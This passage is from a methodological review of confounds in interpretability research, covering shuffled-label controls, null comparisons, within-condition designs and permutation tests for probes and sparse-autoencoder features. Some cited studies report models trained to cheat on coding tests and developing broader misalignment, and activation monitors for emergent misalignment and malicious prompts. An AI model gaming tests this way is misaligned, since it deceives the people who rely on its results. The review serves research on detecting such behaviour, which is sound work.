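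Ma and colleagues similarly limit their conclusion to individual features selected by activation differences. They don't rule out features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that many features represent jointly or nonlinearly. They recommend treating a feature's correlation with reasoning text as a hypothesis to test.

SAEs that encode passages rather than single tokens give more positive results. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word without any backtracking. They trained SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B-Base to encode the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens, and compared them with two SAEs that encode each token separately.

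For each SAE, they selected a feature for backtracking and tested it on passages with the usual cue words removed. The features from the token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5 per cent of these passages, but the feature from one passage-level SAE detected 66 per cent. The model's activations therefore contain information about backtracking that does not depend on the cue words, and a single feature can capture much of it. But one of the token-level SAEs had the best overall detection rate for reasoning in the original passages, which still contained the cue words.

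## Which control datasets expose a confound?

Wang and colleagues made a control dataset by removing the cue words from their passages. On this dataset, a feature for the cue words would give different results from a feature for backtracking. Other controls test other explanations for a high score, and a feature or probe that passes one control can still fail another.

| Control | What passing it can rule out | What it leaves open |
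|---|---|---|
| Random label for each word | The probe memorised a label for each word | Confounds with the model, template or dataset |
| Labels shuffled across all the data | Chance, or an error in the procedure | Any confound that really correlates with the outcome |
| Labels shuffled inside each condition | Differences between those conditions | Conditions that nobody recorded |
| Null comparison (condition differs, outcome does not) | A response to the condition alone | Confounds that occur only alongside the outcome |
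| Classifier given only surface features | The surface features it was given | Other surface features |
| Predicting the condition from the activations | The condition as a cue, if prediction fails | Whether the candidate uses the cue, if prediction succeeds |
| Matched benign fine-tune | The effect of fine-tuning on the same subject | Other differences between the two training sets |

### Random labels for each word

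A probe with enough capacity may learn a task from its training examples, so its accuracy may be weak evidence of what the activations represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, which tested probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. "Run", for example, might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Because these tags don't depend on grammar, a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

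Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The more expressive probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 21 on the control, so its extra capacity mostly helped it memorise. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes individual words easier to identify.

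Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) ran the control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. With random weights, control accuracy fell from 48.8 to 35.8 per cent for a linear probe, from 69.6 to 45.7 for a probe with a hidden layer, and from 74.5 to 7.7 for the paper's own method, which tunes a prompt instead of training a separate classifier. These drops should have been small if the control measured only a probe's capacity to memorise. The prompting method ranks worst of the three by the control task, because it was the least selective on the trained model, but best by the random-weights control, because it learned the least about real parts of speech from the random model.

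Neither control is designed to detect a confound with a condition, such as which model wrote a response. A probe that detects authorship could still have high selectivity, because random word tags are unrelated to authorship. Ranking single dictionary features by correlation doesn't involve training a classifier, so there is no classifier memorisation to control for.

### Shuffling labels across the data or inside conditions

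Another common control shuffles the outcome labels across all the responses and repeats the analysis. This shows what score to expect if the activations had no relation to the outcome. It can also correct for choosing the best of many candidates if the researcher compares the highest real score with the highest score from each shuffle. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) does this for a feature with an activation difference of 31.55. Over 200 shuffles, the largest difference in the dictionary averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55.

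Luck is therefore unlikely to explain that feature's rank, but a confound still could. Shuffling labels across the whole dataset breaks the outcome's link to the condition as well as to everything else, so a feature that tracks the condition also loses its correlation with the outcome. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) overlooks this. It trains probes to predict whether models answer medical questions correctly. AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.77 with the real labels and averaged 0.488 with shuffled ones, so the paper concludes that the probes read correctness and "not spurious structure in the hidden states". But if the models did better in some medical specialties than in others, a probe that recognised only the specialty would show the same drop. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*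 (2026) treats its own shuffle results as evidence that performance depends on the labels, but not as evidence of "freedom from other confounding".

The remedy is to shuffle labels only among responses from the same condition. Suppose models A and B each write ten responses, and eight of A's and two of B's show the behaviour. Feature f is active on all of A's responses and none of B's. Feature g is active on most responses that show the behaviour, whichever model wrote them.

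| Responses | Number | f active | g active |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the behaviour | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| A, without | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B, with the behaviour | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B, without | 8 | 0 | 2 |

Both features are active on eight of the ten responses with the behaviour and two of the ten without it, so both have an activation difference of 0.6. There are 184,756 ways to assign ten behaviour labels to 20 responses, and 2,126 of them give a difference of at least 0.6, so the p-value is 0.012 for both features. Shuffling the labels across all the data therefore doesn't distinguish the two features.

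Shuffling labels within each model keeps eight in A and two in B, which allows 2,025 arrangements. Feature f is always active in A's responses, so moving labels among them doesn't change its difference, which is 0.6 in every arrangement and gives a p-value of 1. For g, the difference averages 0.12 and reaches 0.6 in only 36 arrangements, which gives a p-value of 0.018. The test correctly detects an association within the models for g but not for f.

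*Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) proves the general result behind this example. On average, shuffling within conditions removes the within-condition part of the covariance and leaves the part due to the condition means. For a classifier, the researcher shuffles the labels before training and retrains after each shuffle, so that the classifier can still learn the condition. In one simulation, the real AUROC was about 0.98 and the shuffled values were close to 0.9, so the confound accounted for much of the performance, but the classifier had also learned something about the outcome. In another simulation, the real value of about 0.75 was well within the shuffled range (p = 0.59), so there was no sign that the classifier had learned anything except the confound.

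The average shuffled score is a biased estimate of the confound's contribution whenever the feature is also directly related to the outcome. Chaibub Neto originally used this estimate, and Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019) demonstrate the bias in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*. If model A misbehaves more often than model B, a feature for the misbehaviour will have a higher mean in A. Shuffling within each model preserves this difference, so the average includes some of the real effect. *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) raises a related concern. The bias in the average does not invalidate the p-value, which tests only for a relation within the conditions.

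Shuffling the outcome within conditions works only if the outcome varies inside them, as with a within-condition correlation. If the outcome doesn't vary, every feature has a p-value of 1. Finer conditions leave fewer possible arrangements, but they can remove several confounds at once. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a probe on Pythia-160M predicts which category of meaning a token belongs to, and the control shuffles categories only among tokens matched on properties such as frequency, length and capitalisation. The test is coarse because it uses only 20 shuffles per category.

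### Comparisons in which the outcome does not differ

In a null comparison, the condition differs but the outcome does not. One example is the earlier test on honest text from two models, which exposed a confound in the lie detectors. A researcher can check a ranking the same way by comparing models A and B only on responses without the behaviour. On those responses in the example above, feature f averages 1 for A and 0 for B, while feature g averages 0 for A and 0.25 for B. Only f is higher for A, the model that misbehaves more.

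Some null comparisons are too easy to pass because they leave out the confound. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tests a method for finding features that fine-tuning has changed. It runs the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and reports no false discoveries. This is a useful check for errors in the method itself, but it can't expose features that respond to fine-tuning in general, because neither copy was fine-tuned further.

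Even a well-chosen null comparison misses confounds that occur only with the outcome. If only refusals open with an apology, a feature for apologies will be inactive on all the other responses, whichever model wrote them. To expose this confound, a control dataset would need to include refusals without apologies or compliant responses with apologies.

### Classifiers given only surface features

A researcher can also measure how well surface features predict the label without the model's activations. If word counts and punctuation do as well as a probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model represents anything more abstract.

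Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, applies this control to benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. An activation probe for contamination learns to separate texts that the model may have seen from texts that it has not. Braun gave a second classifier four kinds of information that do not depend on what the model under test has memorised:

- the average of the text's token embeddings, taken before the model's first layer
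- the frequencies of short character sequences
- simple statistics, such as length and the share of digits and punctuation
- how predictable the text is to another model that has not been trained on the texts in question

The accuracy of this surface-only classifier depended on how the two sets of texts had been put together.

| Texts compared | Surface-only accuracy |
|---|---|
| WikiMIA: Wikipedia text from before and after a cutoff date | 0.855–0.856 |
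| Training and validation text from the Pile (GitHub and Wikipedia) | 0.490–0.521 |
| PIQA questions, randomly divided into inserted and withheld | 0.508–0.515 |

The WikiMIA texts are easy to separate by date alone because newer articles cover different events, so a probe's success on them is weak evidence of memorisation. Braun cites an earlier activation probe that reached an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA, but only 0.540 and 0.519 on models whose seen and unseen questions came from the same datasets.

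Subtracting the surface-only accuracy from the probe's accuracy and treating any excess as memorisation can produce false positives. Braun tested this method on synthetic activations that differed only in surface properties, so every detection was a false positive. The false-positive rate was 3 per cent with 96 surface features, 53 per cent with 400 and 99 per cent with 1,200. More surface features make the control look more thorough but are harder to fit with the same number of examples. The surface-only accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570, so the probe's excess grew.

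Braun instead tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. The surface-only accuracy is the same at every layer, so it cancels out. But accuracy can vary across layers for reasons unrelated to memorisation, and Braun estimates this variation with a null comparison, called a placebo. The placebo divides texts the model has not seen into two groups that differ on the surface about as much as the original sets do. Accuracy on the placebo varied across layers by 12.6 to 29.1 percentage points for the WikiMIA texts, but by only 2.7 to 3.9 points for the Pile texts.

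The PIQA questions gave the cleanest test, because other researchers had inserted a random selection of them into the training data of models with 1.4 billion parameters. One of Braun's four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075, but the placebo correction depends on how the unseen texts are divided. The correction's standard deviation over repeated divisions was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the statistic under shuffled labels, and including this uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745. The low p-value was also for questions inserted seven times, while questions inserted 50 times gave no significant result. Braun therefore reports no contamination, even though the models had been trained on the inserted questions. The control removed a false signal, but the corrected test may be too weak to detect real contamination.

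### Predicting the condition from the activations

Training a probe to predict the condition is an easy way to check whether the activations contain information about a confound. Such probes usually succeed, as did the one that identified the source dataset of reasoning questions with 100 per cent accuracy. A successful probe shows that a probe for the outcome could have used the condition, but not that it did. Failure is more informative, though a linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear one would find.

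Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest a more specific check that uses the suspect classifier's output instead of training a new classifier. They test whether the suspect classifier's score still varies with the condition among cases with the same outcome. Feature f would fail this test completely, since its activation reveals which model produced a response whether or not the response shows the behaviour.

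They applied the test to a classifier that detects Parkinson's disease from smartphone data, where age was the confound. They tried using regression to predict each measurement from age and keeping only the part that age didn't predict. The classifier's scores still tracked age, possibly because the regression had removed only the linear part of the relationship. They also tried matching participants so that age no longer differed between people with and without the disease. This classifier's scores also varied with age, but that could no longer inflate its accuracy because age was now unrelated to the diagnosis.

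### A benign fine-tune matched to the one under study

When the condition is fine-tuning itself, the control is a benign fine-tune, like the model trained on good medical advice in the earlier example. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) created closely matched training data by taking dangerous advice about extreme sports and having GPT-4o write a benign answer to each of the same prompts. They fine-tuned four models on each version with three random seeds, for a total of 24 runs. They measured how far each model's average activation moved along seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking.

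Models gave misaligned responses 7.4 to 26.4 per cent of the time after dangerous fine-tuning, and at most 0.46 per cent of the time after benign fine-tuning. But benign fine-tuning still moved the activations 72 per cent as much as dangerous fine-tuning in the Llama model, and 65 per cent as much in the Qwen model. The pattern of movement across the seven traits was more informative than its size. A monitor that Nghiem and colleagues had fitted to other datasets missed 6.2 per cent of the misaligned checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) and flagged 0.9 per cent of the others. The dangerous and benign answers may still differ in style too.

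Comparing against a matched benign model can also rank irrelevant features highly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* ranks features by the difference between a model trained on harmful advice and one trained on good advice in the same field. Most of the top 200 features appeared unrelated to alignment. They responded to particular tokens, or to the structure of the prompt or conversation. All the experiments used a single random seed, so some of these features may reflect the variation between training runs that Chen and colleagues measured. Others may respond to real differences in how the two models write.

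### Setting the correlation in advance

Researchers rarely know all the concepts in natural text or how strongly they are correlated. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, instead generated sentences from a grammar and labelled each one for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. This let them control how strongly two concepts were correlated, for instance by adding more sentences that were both positive and about science. They trained probes and several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for 382,459 of these sentences, and tested them on another 1,007.

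The main correlational measure takes the feature that correlates best with each concept and averages these correlations. Probes, which learn from the labels, scored well above SAEs until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.9, although the probes' scores began to fall at about 0.5. One kind of SAE, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, kept a steady score even when the two concepts always occurred together. By other measures, most SAE features predicted only one concept, but each concept was spread over about ten features.

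These results suggest that steering with a concept's best feature should change that concept and little else. Mueller and colleagues tested this with the SAE features. They set each one to five times its maximum activation and used probes on the model's final layer to measure the effect on every concept. Their steering selectivity (unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure) is the effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of the effects on all values of the other concepts. The table gives its average for a weak (0.1) and a strong (0.9) correlation in the training data.

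| SAE | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a sparsity penalty | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| With a fixed number of active features | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Trained on sentence pairs | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Each sum includes seven to nine values of other concepts, such as past tense or the news domain, so a score of 0.25 means that each of these shifted, on average, about half as much as the intended concept. Some individual features did much better, with selectivity as high as 1.29. Steering with two features at once added their effects together, so interactions between features do not explain the unwanted changes.

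Steering was also no more selective overall when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the training data. So correlated training data can't be the main reason for the side effects, and removing a confound from the data would not be enough to make a feature selective. The experiment is less informative about confounded rankings, because Mueller and colleagues put the correlation into the data they used to train the probes and SAEs. In the failures described earlier, the correlation was in the data that researchers used to rank the features.

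## How do within-condition designs work, and when do they fail?

Mueller and colleagues set the correlation between condition and outcome in advance. Researchers can rarely do that, but they can limit comparisons to responses from the same condition. Several designs take this approach, and they differ in which confounds they remove and how much data they need.

### Subtracting condition means

For each response i from condition k, the researcher subtracts the condition's mean from both the activation and the outcome, then correlates what is left:

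z̃ᵢ = zᵢ − z̄ₖ and ỹᵢ = yᵢ − ȳₖ

r = Σ z̃ᵢỹᵢ / √(Σ z̃ᵢ² · Σ ỹᵢ²)

Subtracting each condition's mean from both the activations and the outcome keeps the covariance within conditions and removes the covariance between condition means. This cancels anything that shifts a candidate feature's activation equally on every response in a condition, even if the researcher doesn't know what it is. In the earlier example, feature f's correlation falls to zero and feature g keeps its within-model correlation of 0.20. Subtracting the means from the activations alone would give the same covariance, but g's correlation would be 0.16 because the outcome would still vary between conditions.

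The researcher can also compute an estimate θₖ in each condition and average the estimates, weighting each by its number of responses nₖ minus one:

θ = Σ (nₖ − 1)θₖ / Σ (nₖ − 1)

If θₖ is a covariance, averaging it across conditions ranks features the same way as subtracting the condition means. A condition in which half of the responses show the behaviour then counts about five times as much as an equally large one in which 5 per cent do, because the outcome varies more in the first. If θₖ is a correlation, averaging weights conditions only by size.

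Guo and colleagues use these weights in their work on dictionary features, grouping prompts by task, correct answer and length in tokens. When they pooled all the prompts for a task, differences between groups accounted for most of the typical probe coefficient, so the coefficients largely reflected differences in answer and length. But these narrow groups had at most eleven test prompts each.

The same method works for probes. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, studied models that write code by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. They had each model attempt each programming problem several times and subtracted the problem's mean activation before fitting a probe for whether the code passed its tests. They then computed AUROC separately for each problem and averaged the results, so differences in difficulty between problems could not raise the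 score. For DiffuCoder-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.842, but a simple measure of the model's confidence in its own tokens reached 0.838 on the same attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, confidence did better than the probe (0.703 versus 0.677). The probes therefore detect something related to correctness, but it may be little more than the model's confidence.

### Several completions of one prompt

The narrowest useful condition is one prompt given to one model. The researcher samples several completions, scores each for the behaviour, and keeps the J prompts that produced completions both with and without it. The score for a candidate is its average difference within a prompt:

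D = (1/J) Σ (mean of z with the behaviour − mean of z without it)

Comparing completions from the same model to the same prompt controls for the model's identity and everything about the prompt, including its topic, template, source dataset and difficulty. OpenAI has used paired completions in this way with attribution scores.

The design does not cancel differences between the completions, such as length, correctness and wording. A refusal is usually shorter than an answer, so a feature that activates on short texts can still rank first. The design also can't test features on the prompt's tokens. The model processes the prompt before it writes anything, so the activations there are the same for every completion and D is zero.

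*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows both the value and the limits of such pairs. Kirin sampled answers to 1,164 logic questions from Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its layers four times for each token. Kirin then used a probe on the first 48 tokens of each answer, before the model had stated a conclusion, to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Across questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.683, barely above the 0.681 of a baseline that used token confidence and simple facts about the question. The probe might therefore have learned only which questions were hard.

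Kirin then compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74 per cent of 73 held-out pairs (95 per cent interval 64 to 83), while the baseline did so in 52 per cent. Question difficulty cannot explain this result, but wording can, since a classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens was right in 75 per cent of the pairs.

Across all 237 pairs, the probe was right in 76 per cent of those where the incorrect answer stated its conclusion first, but in only 52 per cent of the others. The probe may have mainly detected that the model was heading for an early conclusion, although Kirin ran this check only after seeing the main result.

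### Crossing the condition with the outcome

A researcher who can collect new data can include every combination of condition and outcome in equal numbers. With models A and B, and with 1 and 0 for responses with and without the behaviour, the effect of the behaviour is

½ [(z̄_A1 − z̄_A0) + (z̄_B1 − z̄_B0)]

Each bracket compares a model with itself, so a constant difference between the models cancels. Both models now show the behaviour equally often, so this difference doesn't confound the pooled correlation either. If we instead subtract the second bracket from the first, we see whether the relation differs between the models.

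*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses crossing to separate the date of the event in a question from whether the model answers correctly. Tests of whether a model's activations reveal a wrong answer often combine easy questions about events before the model's training cutoff with questions about later events, so a probe can do well by recognising recent dates. The paper's benchmark adds 153 obscure questions about earlier events, which a model could have learned about but often gets wrong. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62 per cent of the well-known questions correctly, 33 per cent of the obscure ones and 19 per cent of those about later events.

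On questions about earlier events, the correctness probe beat the best question-based baseline by only 3.0 percentage points. On the obscure questions alone, it did 2.5 points worse. Both differences are within the variation between test folds, so there is little evidence that this model's activations contain more information about correctness than the question does.

All 147 refusals in the benchmark were responses to questions about events after the cutoff. The paper could therefore separate the effect of refusing from the effect of the cutoff only by comparing these refusals with wrong answers to other questions about events after the cutoff.

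### Matching and regression

Length and difficulty vary from response to response, so a researcher may not be able to treat them as conditions. Matching pairs each response that shows the behaviour with one that does not but has nearly the same length and difficulty:

D = (1/n₁) Σ (zᵢ − z of the match for i)

Here n₁ is the number of matched pairs. Matching cancels the effect of the nuisance variables used to form the pairs, whatever the shape of their relation to the activation, as long as the matches are close. Responses without a close match drop out.

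Regression keeps every response. The researcher predicts the activation from the measured nuisances x₁, x₂ and so on,

zᵢ = a + b₁x₁ᵢ + b₂x₂ᵢ + … + eᵢ

does the same for the outcome, and correlates the two sets of leftovers. If the only nuisances are indicators for the conditions, this is identical to subtracting the condition means. For a nuisance such as length, it removes only the linear part of the relation unless the researcher adds curved terms. Neither matching nor regression removes a nuisance that nobody measured.

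In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used both methods on maths problems attempted by Qwen3 models. They resampled each failed attempt from intermediate points to see whether the model could still have reached the correct answer. They called an attempt a "near miss" if it could have done so throughout, and a "PIT" if one step partway through put the correct answer practically out of reach. A probe for correctness wrongly rated 81 per cent of the 8B model's PITs as likely to be correct, compared with 47 per cent of its near misses.

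The two kinds of failure might differ in length or difficulty, so the researchers fitted a regression that controlled for length, difficulty, the position of the answer, and the highest success rate at any point in the attempt. With these controls, the gap shrank from 34 percentage points to 12.5. For the 4B model it was 3.7 points, below the 8 points they had set in advance as the smallest difference worth counting.

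They also checked whether the probe's confidence dropped at the step that caused a PIT. Confidence might vary with position, so they compared this step with others at a similar position in the same attempt. The drop remained for the 8B model, but they detected none for the 4B model, for which they had about a tenth as many cases. Position was a strong cue. A simple rule that used only the attempt's length located the critical step at least as well as any single probe they tested.

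### Using SAE features to adjust for text

Topic and wording have too many dimensions to match directly, so Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, reduce them to SAE features. Their approach is meant for social science questions, such as whether reading news on a phone makes people more likely to share it. An article's topic may affect both the device people use and their willingness to share, so the SAE features are variables to adjust for rather than candidate explanations to rank.

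The method has four steps:

1. Compute an embedding of each text and train an SAE on the embeddings, with 128 features, of which 32 are active on each text.
2. Predict the treatment (here, phone or computer) from the features, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
3. Test on held-out texts whether the excluded features improve the prediction. If they do, relax the penalty and repeat.
4. Estimate the treatment's effect by matching texts on the selected features, or by double machine learning, which combines one model of the treatment with another of the outcome.

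To test the method, Zhong and colleagues used real newsgroup posts and EU laws but simulated the treatment T and the outcome Y:

Y = 2T + γU + noise

U is the topic, which affects the chance of treatment, and γ sets its effect on the outcome. The true effect of treatment is 2. The method uses the text but not U. The table shows the average error of the estimates over 100 simulations and, in brackets, the share of treated texts that matching kept. The topic model is an older method that describes texts by their word frequencies.

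| Confounding topic | No adjustment | Topic model | All SAE features | Selected SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 0.153 | 0.115 (2.2%) | 0.036 (0.29%) | 0.031 (15%) |
| Religion | 0.087 | 0.047 (2.4%) | 0.006 (0.40%) | 0.039 (82%) |
| Computers, religion or other | 0.157 | 0.104 (2.1%) | 0.021 (0.30%) | 0.027 (4.8%) |
| Five subjects of EU laws | 0.286 | 0.034 (21%) | 0.034 (0.25%) | 0.031 (0.42%) |

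Matching on all the SAE features removed at least three quarters of the bias in every setting, but it discarded more than 99 per cent of the treated texts. Matching on selected features kept many more of the newsgroup posts. However, the confidence intervals then contained the true effect in only 65 to 77 per cent of those simulations, compared with 91 to 95 per cent with all the features. Double machine learning also reduced the bias, but its intervals were so narrow that none contained the true effect.

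The SAE features' advantage over the topic model depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the values for matching. With a different cut-off, the topic model's bias in the three newsgroup settings fell to between 0.010 and 0.041, close to that of the SAE features. On the EU laws, where one text could have several subjects, the topic model had about as much bias as the SAE features and kept far more texts, but its intervals were less reliable.

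Reading the selected features to see whether they make sense, as Zhong and colleagues suggest, is a weak check. When the confounding topic was computers, the method selected a feature for yeast infections in 79 of 100 simulations, presumably because it helped to identify posts about something other than computers.

The method also assumes that the text contains all the confounding information, that the treatment has the same effect in every case, and that the text existed before the treatment. The last assumption limits its use in interpretability. A researcher could match prompts on SAE features, but matching completions may violate the assumption, because a model writes its completion after computing the activations under study, and those activations may affect the wording.

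### Holding out whole conditions

A researcher can also select features or train a probe on some conditions and test it on another. With several datasets, the usual procedure holds out each in turn:

score for dataset i = performance on dataset i after training on all the others

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this to probes that detect malicious prompts, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. In ordinary cross-validation, where prompts from the same dataset appear in both training and test data, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out whole datasets, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

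Holding out a dataset doesn't remove a confound, because the probe can still learn which of its training datasets are malicious. What it learned is less useful on the held-out dataset, so the score falls. The drop may also include real differences between kinds of attack.

Fomin then used the procedure to look for unreliable dictionary features. Let wⱼ be feature j's weight in a classifier trained on all the datasets. Its retention is

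rⱼ = min over i of (wⱼ without dataset i / wⱼ)

A feature with a retention near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out, while one with a low or negative retention depends heavily on a single dataset. Fomin classified features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. These made up 28 per cent of the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama and 44 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the Llama figure from 14 to 56 per cent.

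Low retention does not prove that a feature is a shortcut, because a feature for a real kind of attack that occurs in only one dataset would also lose its weight, and weights can move between correlated features. Removing the 14 flagged features from the Llama classifier changed its AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, so Fomin does not claim that these features cause the drop in performance on new datasets.

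### Too little variation within conditions

A condition in which the outcome never varies contributes nothing to a within-condition comparison. After Fomin merged two of the datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A researcher who subtracted dataset means would have to rely on the other six.

The same problem arises with repeated completions. If a behaviour appears with probability p in each completion, the chance that m completions include both kinds is

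1 − pᵐ − (1 − p)ᵐ

If a behaviour appears in 5 per cent of completions, the chance that a prompt produces completions both with and without it is 19 per cent with four completions and 64 per cent with 20. In practice, the rate varies between prompts, and many prompts never produce the behaviour. Miglani and colleagues started with 120 problems and five DiffuCoder attempts at each, but only 19 problems had both passing and failing attempts. Prompts that produce both outcomes are also unusual, because the model behaves inconsistently on them.

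Small samples then leave the result unclear. It takes about 200 independent pairs to distinguish a probe with 60 per cent accuracy from chance, and pairs from the same prompt are not independent. Kirin repeated the within-question test on 2,000 grade-school maths problems, but the model was so accurate that only 93 provided usable pairs. The probe was right in 53 per cent of these pairs, with an interval from 45 to 61 per cent, which is consistent with either chance or a modest real effect.

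More data does not help when the nuisance and the outcome coincide completely, as they did for Sahoo and colleagues' reasoning modes. Partial cases are easier to overlook. Subhnil and colleagues also identified "capability gaps", attempts that were hopeless from the start. By definition, the highest success rate is at most 0.1 in a capability gap and above 0.1 in a PIT. The two never overlap on this variable, so a regression that controlled for it would be comparing cases that do not exist. The researchers therefore compared the two without controls.

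### Effects that differ between conditions

Effects in opposite directions can cancel when averaged over conditions. If a feature is 0.5 higher on responses with the behaviour in model A and 0.5 lower in model B, its average difference is zero, although it is correlated with the behaviour in both models.

Teng and Lin distinguish heterogeneous effects from confounding. When a confounder alone causes Simpson's paradox, the effect is consistent across groups but differs from the pooled result, whereas heterogeneous effects differ from group to group. Researchers should therefore look at the estimates for each condition before averaging them. A narrow confidence interval around the average is not evidence that the effect is consistent across conditions.

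### Removing the effect along with the confound

Subtracting condition means can also remove the effect a researcher is looking for. Suppose fine-tuning raises a feature from 0 to 1 on every response, and this causes the model to misbehave in 60 per cent of its responses instead of 2 per cent. Within each model, the feature is constant, and chance in sampling determines which responses show the misbehaviour. Subtracting each model's mean therefore makes the feature zero everywhere, and it falls to the bottom of the ranking even though it caused the increase in misbehaviour.

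The ranking that found the toxic persona feature used only differences between models, and subtracting each model's mean would have reduced all of those differences to zero. A feature that merely identifies the fine-tuned model would have the same activations as the toxic persona feature, so no adjustment to this data can remove one and keep the other.

Whether to subtract the means therefore depends on the question. Researchers should compare responses within a model to explain why it refuses in one and not another. If they want to explain why a fine-tuned model refuses more often than the original, they need the difference between the models, along with a control such as a matched benign fine-tune.

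Other adjustments carry the same risk. If a feature causes misbehavior by making the model write longer answers, controlling for length removes part of the feature's effect. Fomin removed the 16 activation directions that best identified the source dataset. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on one dataset and falling by 34.4 on another. Removing 16 random directions barely changed the average. Some of the directions that identify datasets probably also help to identify attacks.

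Adjusting for the wrong variable can create a correlation. Teng and Lin warn against conditioning on a collider, a variable that depends on both of the things being compared. Suppose a feature is active on half of 100 responses, half show a behaviour, and the two are unrelated, so there are 25 responses for each combination. A monitor flags every response that has the behaviour or an active feature, and a researcher studies only the 75 flagged ones. Among these, the feature is active on half of the responses with the behaviour and all of those without it, so studying only flagged responses has created a strong negative correlation.

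### Counting models instead of responses

When the question is about differences between models, each model counts as one observation, no matter how many responses it writes. Suppose ten models write 1,000 responses each, and differences between models account for a tenth of the variance in a feature. For estimating an average across models, these 10,000 responses contain about as much information as 100 independent ones. For comparisons within prompts, each prompt counts as one observation, which is why Kirin computed confidence intervals by resampling questions rather than answers.

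An exact permutation test treats models as the unit by reassigning whole models to the two groups in every possible way. With five models per group, there are 252 assignments. If the groups separate perfectly, only the real assignment and the one that swaps the two groups give a difference as large as the observed one. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/252, or about 0.008.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to cheat on coding tests, then measured its misalignment in unrelated situations. In some runs, they first trained the model on synthetic documents that describe such cheating as acceptable, to see whether this would limit the misalignment, but it increased the misalignment instead.

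The error bars in their main chart come from individual evaluation samples pooled over the runs, which they acknowledge can understate the variation between runs. They therefore also reduced each run to a single score. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Of the 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine, only the actual choice gives a difference this large in either direction, so the p-value is 1/126, again about 0.008, which is the lowest this test could give. It rose to 0.016 when they left out one of the evaluations. The four runs appear to share one document-trained starting model, so the test covers variation between reinforcement learning runs but not between rounds of document training.

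A p-value of 0.008 is good evidence for one comparison chosen in advance, but not for the best of thousands of features. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 16,384 features, the corrected threshold is 0.05 / 16,384, or about 0.000003. The table shows how many models a researcher needs to reach that threshold.

| Models per group | Smallest possible p-value | Features expected to separate the groups perfectly by chance |
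|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 1,638 |
| 5 | 0.0079 | 130 |
| 8 | 0.00016 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.000011 | 0.18 |
| 11 | 0.0000028 | 0.05 |

With fewer than 11 models per group, even a feature that perfectly separates the two groups cannot pass. Collecting more responses from the same models does not change this.

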